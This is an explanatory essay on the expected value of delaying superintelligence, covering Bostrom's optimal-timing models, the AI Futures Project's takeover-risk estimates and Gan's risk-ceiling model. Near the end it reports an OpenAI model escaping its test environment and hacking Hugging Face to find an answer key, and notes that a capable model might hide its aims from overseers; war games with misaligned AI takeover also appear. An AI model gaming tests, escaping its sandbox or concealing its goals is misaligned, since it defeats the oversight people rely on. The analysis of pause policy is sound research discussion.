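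Here *m0* is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), *m1* is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the speed of safety progress (0.105 when risk falls by 10 percent a year). When the risk is above this level, waiting a little longer gains more expected years of life than it loses. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the level is 18.6 percent, and a starting risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

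| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

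These delays are short mainly because a successful launch would add so many years of life. If it added 20 years instead of 1,360, the same formula would give a delay of almost 11 years, instead of 8 months, starting from a 20 percent risk.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Three further assumptions change the results. Each row below adds one assumption to those in the rows above. The delays come from Bostrom's tables for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The second column applies his formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching.

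| Assumption added | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay from a 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

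Discounting future years more than halves the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe, which is 97 percent without discounting. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years with superintelligence is worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years expected without it are worth 18. People who care less about the distant future therefore have less reason to accept the risk of launching.

A better life after the launch makes people more impatient, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best delay with a starting risk of 50 percent would still be 3.6 years, because waiting improves the chance of living to see it.

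The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom takes the strength of this aversion from studies of how patients value extra years. Including it lengthens the delays by only a year or two, and people would still launch at a risk of about one in five. If safety research halved the risk every year, they would launch at a risk of about 4 percent.

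### Priority to the worst off

People have 40 years left on average, but the best delay for each person depends heavily on age. In the simplest version of the model, with an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left should want to wait about 4 months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to the people who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay, because old and sick people can't wait long and people with hard lives have less to lose. He adds that people in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich ones but still have fewer years left. He gives no table for this step.

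It also depends on everyone getting the rejuvenation treatment. If the treatment reached poor countries decades late, as many medicines have, people there would face the full risk of extinction for a small share of the benefit, and giving priority to the worst off would favor waiting.

Bostrom rejects the view, held by some people, that about 70 years make a full life and more would add little. He concedes that this view would make the best delay much longer, since young people could lose their full life while old people have already had theirs. But he argues that extra years look unattractive today mainly when they bring illness and loneliness. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

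### Build fast, then pause briefly

Bostrom's most detailed model separates the years before anyone has AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them, then slow as they run out of easier problems.

In one scenario AGI is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5 percent a year. Once AGI exists, less than four months of work removes 30 percent of the remaining risk, and the next year removes another 25 percent. The five years after that remove only 23 percent in total. The best pause therefore usually ends soon after progress slows. It lasts 9 months if launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, 1.3 years at 50 percent and 2.2 years at 80 percent.

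If people could also choose when AGI arrives, Bostrom's model implies that at a starting risk of 50 percent they should build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. At 80 percent, they shouldn't launch early. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then wait before launching it.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but developers can test it as they make it safer. Choosing when to launch based on the test results is then better than fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

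Bostrom's model supports a different limit from the ones most supporters of limits want. A pause in frontier training today would lengthen the period before AGI, when a year of waiting adds much less safety in the model than the first year after AGI exists. But his rates of safety progress are assumptions, and the model places all the danger at launch. If an unreleased AGI could escape, or if spies could copy it, hurrying to build one would be dangerous.

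The pause at the end might also never happen. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for 1.3 years without losing the lead. He suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers were idle.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Badly written rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork. Development might move to less cooperative countries, or into military programs if the rules exempted national security. Like Karnofsky, Bostrom warns that capability could jump dangerously once the pause ended.

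Other items concern politics. Countries might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, a recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, and AI companies might unite against safety researchers. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because each new group of leaders, if healthy and not yet old, would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

Reducing some of these dangers can increase others. Weak enforcement makes secret projects more likely, while strict worldwide enforcement makes a permanent ban or oppressive surveillance more likely. Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research. The list has no probabilities, so it can't show whether a pause would do more harm than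 good. It does show that the delays in his tables assume a pause that works perfectly.

### What changed since "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2003. In "Astronomical Waste", he counted everyone who might ever live, including the vast populations that could settle other galaxies. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while delaying technology would prevent only some of them.

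Suppose humanity's future could last a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of it, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth. That reduction in risk would therefore be worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure was more than 10 million.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they count different people. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best delay is 8 months when only people alive now count, and about 160 years when the whole billion-year future counts. By then, another year of safety work would save less than a billionth of that future.

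The 160-year delay is best only if humanity faces no other risk of extinction in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and superintelligence would end them, the best delay would fall to about 29 years. Binder (2021) weighed AI against such background dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk, so the answer again depends on whose lives count.

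Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He regards it as one part of a more complicated view and leaves an analysis that includes future people for later work.

### Extinction or certain death for some

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader objected that it would then be acceptable for 97 percent of people to face certain death if the other 3 percent each got 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find that trade monstrous. Yet a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is arguably even worse because, as in Jones's model, nobody might be left to rebuild.

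Bostrom replied that the 97 percent comes from his simplest model, and that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. He added that the lottery leaves people with very unequal lives, even if it gives them equal chances. This answers part of the objection, but launching is still optimal in his later models at risks near 20 percent. On the same reasoning, a risk of that size equals the certain death of one person in five.

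### Children, humanity and consent

Many living people want their children to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom considers love for relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents might delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren might hurry it for their grandparents. He leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, and defends this by noting that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. Critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

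Even moderate concern for the future changes the results greatly. One reader proposed letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait in the simplest model would then increase from 9.4 to 19.6 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 18.6 to 6.3 percent.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier in *Full speed ahead!*. He credits Bostrom with shaping his own views on AI risk but calls the paper reckless. He thinks its narrow focus works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present alarming conclusions and then say they aren't his recommendations. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000.

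Häggström's best point is about consent, which the paper never mentions. Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built it. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient needs to know the odds before deciding, and that working them out doesn't settle who should decide. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it doesn't give developers the right to act on it.

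People who would die during a delay have not consented to it either. One defender of faster development compared regulators to someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint while the patient dies. An opponent replied that people don't usually consider slowing research a harm to future patients, since those patients have no right to a discovery nobody has made.

### Other routes to longer life

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom includes this possibility but never estimates how likely it is. In a scenario where AGI is available today, a sudden fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 50 percent starting risk, and from 6.3 to 18 years at 80 percent. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, the pauses are about 15 and 34 years.

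Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, even if the treatments didn't exist yet.

Readers also suggested cryonics, which preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify longer delays. But he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on aging has been slow. He hopes weaker AI will speed up that research, and he considers this another reason to pause late.

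The paper also treats death as the worst possible outcome. The forum post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* lists this among the paper's biggest weaknesses and gives permanent rule by one's political enemies as an example of something worse. If some failed launches led to outcomes worse than death, the highest acceptable risk would be lower than in any of Bostrom's tables.

### Barnett's challenge to the case for delay

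Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that supporters of delay rely on contested moral premises too. Many of them reason, as in "Astronomical Waste", that extinction is so bad because it destroys all future value. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would do that, but an AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilization. If the members of that civilization were conscious, a utilitarian who counts all well-being equally would have to count theirs.

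Barnett therefore thinks the usual case for delay depends on either a preference for the human species or evidence that AI systems would lack consciousness or have worse values. He says supporters of delay rarely provide that evidence. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but argues that anyone who objects for their sake must also count the people who would die waiting for better medicine. On that basis, he favors faster development if the risk of extinction is below about 15 percent, and accepts that delay would be rational if the risk were very high.

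Critics replied that Barnett had no evidence for the strong claim that an AI civilization would be as valuable as ours, and that people may reasonably want a future that contains the things humans care about. Barnett answered that an AI civilization could also turn out better than ours. But if nobody knows which civilization would be better, that uncertainty is a weak reason to take an irreversible step, because waiting keeps both possibilities open.

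Bostrom's 15 percent threshold also leaves out how quickly AI is becoming safer. In his simplest model, people facing a 15 percent risk should launch immediately if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, but wait about two years if it halves every year. So even someone who cares only about people alive today can have good reason to support a pause, if safety research progresses fast enough during it.

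## How much catastrophic risk a year of delay removes

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project roughly estimated how much a slowdown could reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The estimates cover the period between the first AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, that period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of takeover. If the government capped the risk each company could take, the total risk might fall to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead.

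The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". The most detailed economic model of such a delay relies on these numbers.

### Four options and a year's head start

The group would start with the simplest of its four options and move to better but more difficult ones:

- **Halt.** Companies temporarily stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers.
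- **Minimum shares.** At least 70 percent of compute serves customers and 25 percent goes to safety research, which companies must publish. A company that hid work on stronger models in the safety share would pay for it alone and share the results with its competitors.
- **Older models only.** Companies may use AI in their own research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
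- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the government caps it.

The 40 percent estimate is for the risk limit, which would slow companies down and also reward them for withdrawing a model that misbehaved or choosing a safer but less efficient design. Some of the 35-point drop therefore comes from companies making safer choices rather than from extra time.

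The group estimates that America leads China by four to eight months. Because Chinese developers learn so much from American models, it estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore last about a year, while an agreement that included China might last years or even decades.

### The risk estimates in "AI 2040"

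A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2040*, a scenario for such an agreement in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, inspectors check each country's data centers, and developers publish almost all their research.

Even so, the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that AI at the level of human experts is probably weak enough to control but strong enough to transform the economy. If so, a pause at that level would give up much less growth than a pause today. Critics doubt the growth figure, which one economic commentator compared to "science fantasy".

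Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared Plan A with the alternatives. The table shows his median estimates, as reported by Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Risk of takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D: companies race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
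| C+: the US also regulates its own companies | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| B: the US sabotages China's AI projects | 2–3 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% |

In these estimates, the reduction in risk per year of delay varies from plan to plan. Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its risk is 15 points lower, so Lifland must expect most of that gain to come from greater effort on safety. Plan A takes four and a half years longer than Plan C+, and its risk is 27 points lower. That is 6 points per extra year, though part of the reduction presumably comes from publishing the research.

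Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, and his co-authors disagree widely. Their estimates of the risk range from 45 to 90 percent under Plan D and from 19 to 30 percent under Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even under Plan A the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent.

### Lower estimates

Most published estimates are well below 75 percent. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100. In surveys that used their own versions of the question, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

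These figures aren't strictly comparable. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* explains that such estimates differ in what they count as doom, the period they cover and the conditions they assume. The 75 percent applies only if companies race at full speed through the whole period. Someone who gave such a race a one-in-three chance, and saw no danger otherwise, would put the overall risk at 25 percent. But people also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and that disagreement greatly affects what a delay is worth.

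### Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same 18 months in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The developer in the paper starts with half its compute on research into stronger models, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Stronger models also speed up research, so capability improves slowly at first and very quickly at the end.

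Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes every later model less dangerous:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

State hazard is state risk per month, and step hazard is step risk per unit of progress. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both. Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed. Three-quarters of the total risk comes in the last three months, when models are strongest.

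Gan takes the length of the period and the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that each month of safety research lowers later danger by 8.3 percent. Gan chose that figure because it makes a one-year pause reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

### From 75 to 40 percent

A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the start and continues safety research at its usual rate. Gan holds compute constant during this pause, so development afterwards follows its original course.

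- Twelve months of safety research multiply all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861), or 0.356.
- The later hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493.
- Running the current model during the pause adds 0.018.
- The total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40 percent.

Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce the 40 percent figure, so the calculation can't confirm it. In addition, the AI Futures Project's estimate was for a risk limit, which Gan simplified to a 12-month pause.

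The assumed rate of safety progress is high compared with other models of a pause. Risk falls by 8.3 percent a month, or 64 percent a year, while Houlden assumed about 10 or 20 percent a year. The table applies Gan's equation to other starting risks and rates of safety progress. Each entry shows how many percentage points of risk a one-year pause at the start removes.

| Risk without a pause | Later hazard falls 64% a year | 40% a year | 10% a year | Not at all |
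| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 35 | 18 | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| 25% | 15 | 8.8 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 3.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The value of a year's delay depends at least as much on how productive safety research is as on how large the risk is. A pause removes about as much risk when the risk is 75 percent and safety progress is slow as when the risk is 5 percent and progress is fast. Removing even 0.4 percentage points of risk would roughly justify the cost of a year's delay in Sytsma's median run, at the usual US value of a statistical life.

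### What companies do with the freed compute

A pause doesn't automatically increase safety research. Gan assumes that safety knowledge would grow at half its usual rate if companies used all their compute to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's first option. By the same equation, the risk would then fall only to 57 percent. If companies instead moved the compute used for stronger models into safety research, knowledge would grow 2.16 times as fast as usual, and Gan finds the risk would fall to 15 percent.

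A pause of the same length could therefore remove either 18 or 60 percentage points of risk. The gap depends on Gan's guess that half of safety knowledge comes without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. It also depends on regulators being able to tell safety research from work on stronger models, which the AI Futures Project thinks will be very difficult.

### Which months are worth most

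In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the very beginning. One month of waiting there saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard:

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

The first term is the later danger that a month of research removes, and the second is the danger of running the current model for that month. If the risk starts at 75 percent, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

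Later months of delay are less useful because less danger remains to be prevented and the developer is holding a more dangerous model while it waits. After month 15.9, an extra month adds more risk than it removes. If the freed compute goes into safety research, waiting remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. Gan tested this idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of early knowledge becomes useless for the strongest models. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves to month 9.2, but that pause removes only 3 points more risk than an immediate one (47.9 instead of 44.8). With only one of these assumptions, waiting gains almost nothing. Bostrom's multi-stage model supports a late pause more strongly.

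Month zero in Gan's model is the arrival of AI that fully automates coding, so the model doesn't cover an earlier pause. In August, the AI Futures Project's staff had median forecasts for that date ranging from 2027 to 2030. Some thought slowing down aggressively at once would clearly be good, while others expected little or no benefit.

### How a lab can repeat its original path

Gan's calculation of the 40 percent assumes that the developer's compute does not grow during the pause. In the rest of the model, compute keeps growing, and after a year the developer has four times as much. An eighth of its compute is then enough for the work that used to take half. The developer can follow its original path exactly one year late and use the other seven-eighths for safety research or customers.

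Gan uses this to design a policy that puts all compute into safety research first and then repeats the original path. The policy must keep the monthly hazard below a cap of about 1.6 percent per company and delay no advance by more than a year. Its cost to customers depends on how productive regulators can safely assume the research will be.

| | At least as productive as Gan's estimate | Possibly only 69% as productive |
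| --- | --- | --- |
| Months of safety research first | 7.5 | 12 |
| Customers' share of compute afterwards, until development is complete | 39% | None |
| Service value lost over two years | 52% | 100% |
| Service value lost over five years | 4.1% | 13% |
| Remaining risk of catastrophe, at the productivity in the heading | 8% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because Gan expects AI services to become far more valuable. At full speed, the first five years are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two. But customers would have no service for the first 7.5 months under the cheaper policy, and for the first 30 months under the other. Losing service would disrupt businesses much more than a training pause that left existing models in use, and Gan's measure doesn't include the wider damage.

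If safety research is too unproductive, no policy can meet both the hazard cap and the 30-month deadline. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap. At Gan's estimated productivity, bringing it down to the cap would take 17.2 months even if the developer used all its compute for safety. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay, but that would be too short if research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan estimates.

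### Why a delay might achieve little

Safety researchers may need stronger models to make progress. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers without AI help. He thinks a solution in a few years is plausible with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. A year's pause at today's level would add only a year of slow human research, helped by current models.

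The group's war games include examples of this problem. In about ten games, the United States and China began already interested in a deal like Plan A, and the results were much better on average than in games without one. But in roughly two of these, governments restricted compute so tightly that few people could work with AI systems. Safety research made little progress for several years, then a new US administration removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. The games show what informed players consider plausible, though the outcomes depend on what those players already believe about AI.

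Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, is more pessimistic. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his view that people and AI systems working together on the problem would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks Plan A would help mainly if it convinced world leaders to stop development altogether. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in the same post, finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, a delay would remove much less risk.

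### Unused compute and a faster jump

The jump in capability that Karnofsky and Bostrom warn about would be larger if the world kept building data centers during a pause. Kokotajlo thinks that if a deal broke down, developers might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when the deal began. In Gan's model, where research speed rises with the square root of compute, that would make research roughly 3 or 10 times as fast.

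In Gan's model, when compute is growing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing. The developer later moves through the dangerous levels more quickly, so it spends less time running each dangerous model.

However, this result assumes that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Developers moving ten times as fast would have less time to test each model, and Gan acknowledges that the faster catch-up could then add risk.

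"AI 2040" proposes that the United States build its new data centers in Mongolia and that China build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could make sure that the other lost its new chips. This would prevent a sudden jump in AI progress, but at a very high economic cost.

### Rivals outside the agreement

A country that stays outside an agreement can keep creating risk while everyone else waits. If only American companies halted, the United States would have to resume after about a year or fall behind China, and without a lead it might take less care. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down could still help if American companies used the time to improve security, since Chinese spies might otherwise steal the strongest models soon after they were built.

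A global agreement would also have to deal with secret projects. Hamamoto reports an estimate by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to "AI 2040", that governments could track 98.5 percent of existing chips. The team calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need well over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That estimate could be wrong if someone discovered a much more efficient way to train AI. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably publish a method that made superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, so a limit on compute would slow that progress too. If the first reader is right, a cap on large training runs would work only until such a method was published.

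### When slower progress prolongs the danger

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also distinguish state risk from step risk, and Gan uses their reasoning to show how slowing down could increase risk.

If safety research achieves nothing and AI improves at half speed throughout, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. State hazard accounts for half of the total hazard of 1.386, or 0.693, and doubling the time spent at every level adds another 0.693.

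The effect on risk also depends on when the slowdown happens. Gan models two policies that each use up a year of America's lead. One sets minimum shares of compute for other uses, leaving 7.7 percent for research into stronger models. The other allows only older AI models to help with that research. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points, because most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous. The rule on older models raises it by 16.8 points because it slows progress most near the end.

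When safety research does work, minimum shares also reduce risk more reliably. Across ten versions of the model, they lower it by 15 to 71 points, whereas the rule on older models lowers it by as much as 36 points in some versions and raises it by as much as 12 in others. A late slowdown, which the AI Futures Project prefers, therefore depends more on safety research succeeding.

### What is known about safety research

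Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but he gives no figure that could go into Gan's equation. Expert judgment doesn't settle the question either. "AI 2040" gives estimates of the takeover risk under Plan C that range from 20 to 70 percent, even though the people who made them had worked on the same scenario for about a year.

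Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests before and after they change its training. They can also study known failures, such as when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for an answer key. But Kokotajlo points out that a sufficiently capable model might hide its aims until nobody could stop it, so a drop in observed failures might reflect better concealment instead of greater safety.

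The methods must also work on models that don't exist yet. Gan finds that if half of safety knowledge became useless as AI advanced, putting safety research first would keep both promises only if the research were more productive than he estimates.

Researchers could test this by developing a safety method on an older model and checking how well it works on a newer one. If it worked well, regulators could choose the cheaper of Gan's two policies.
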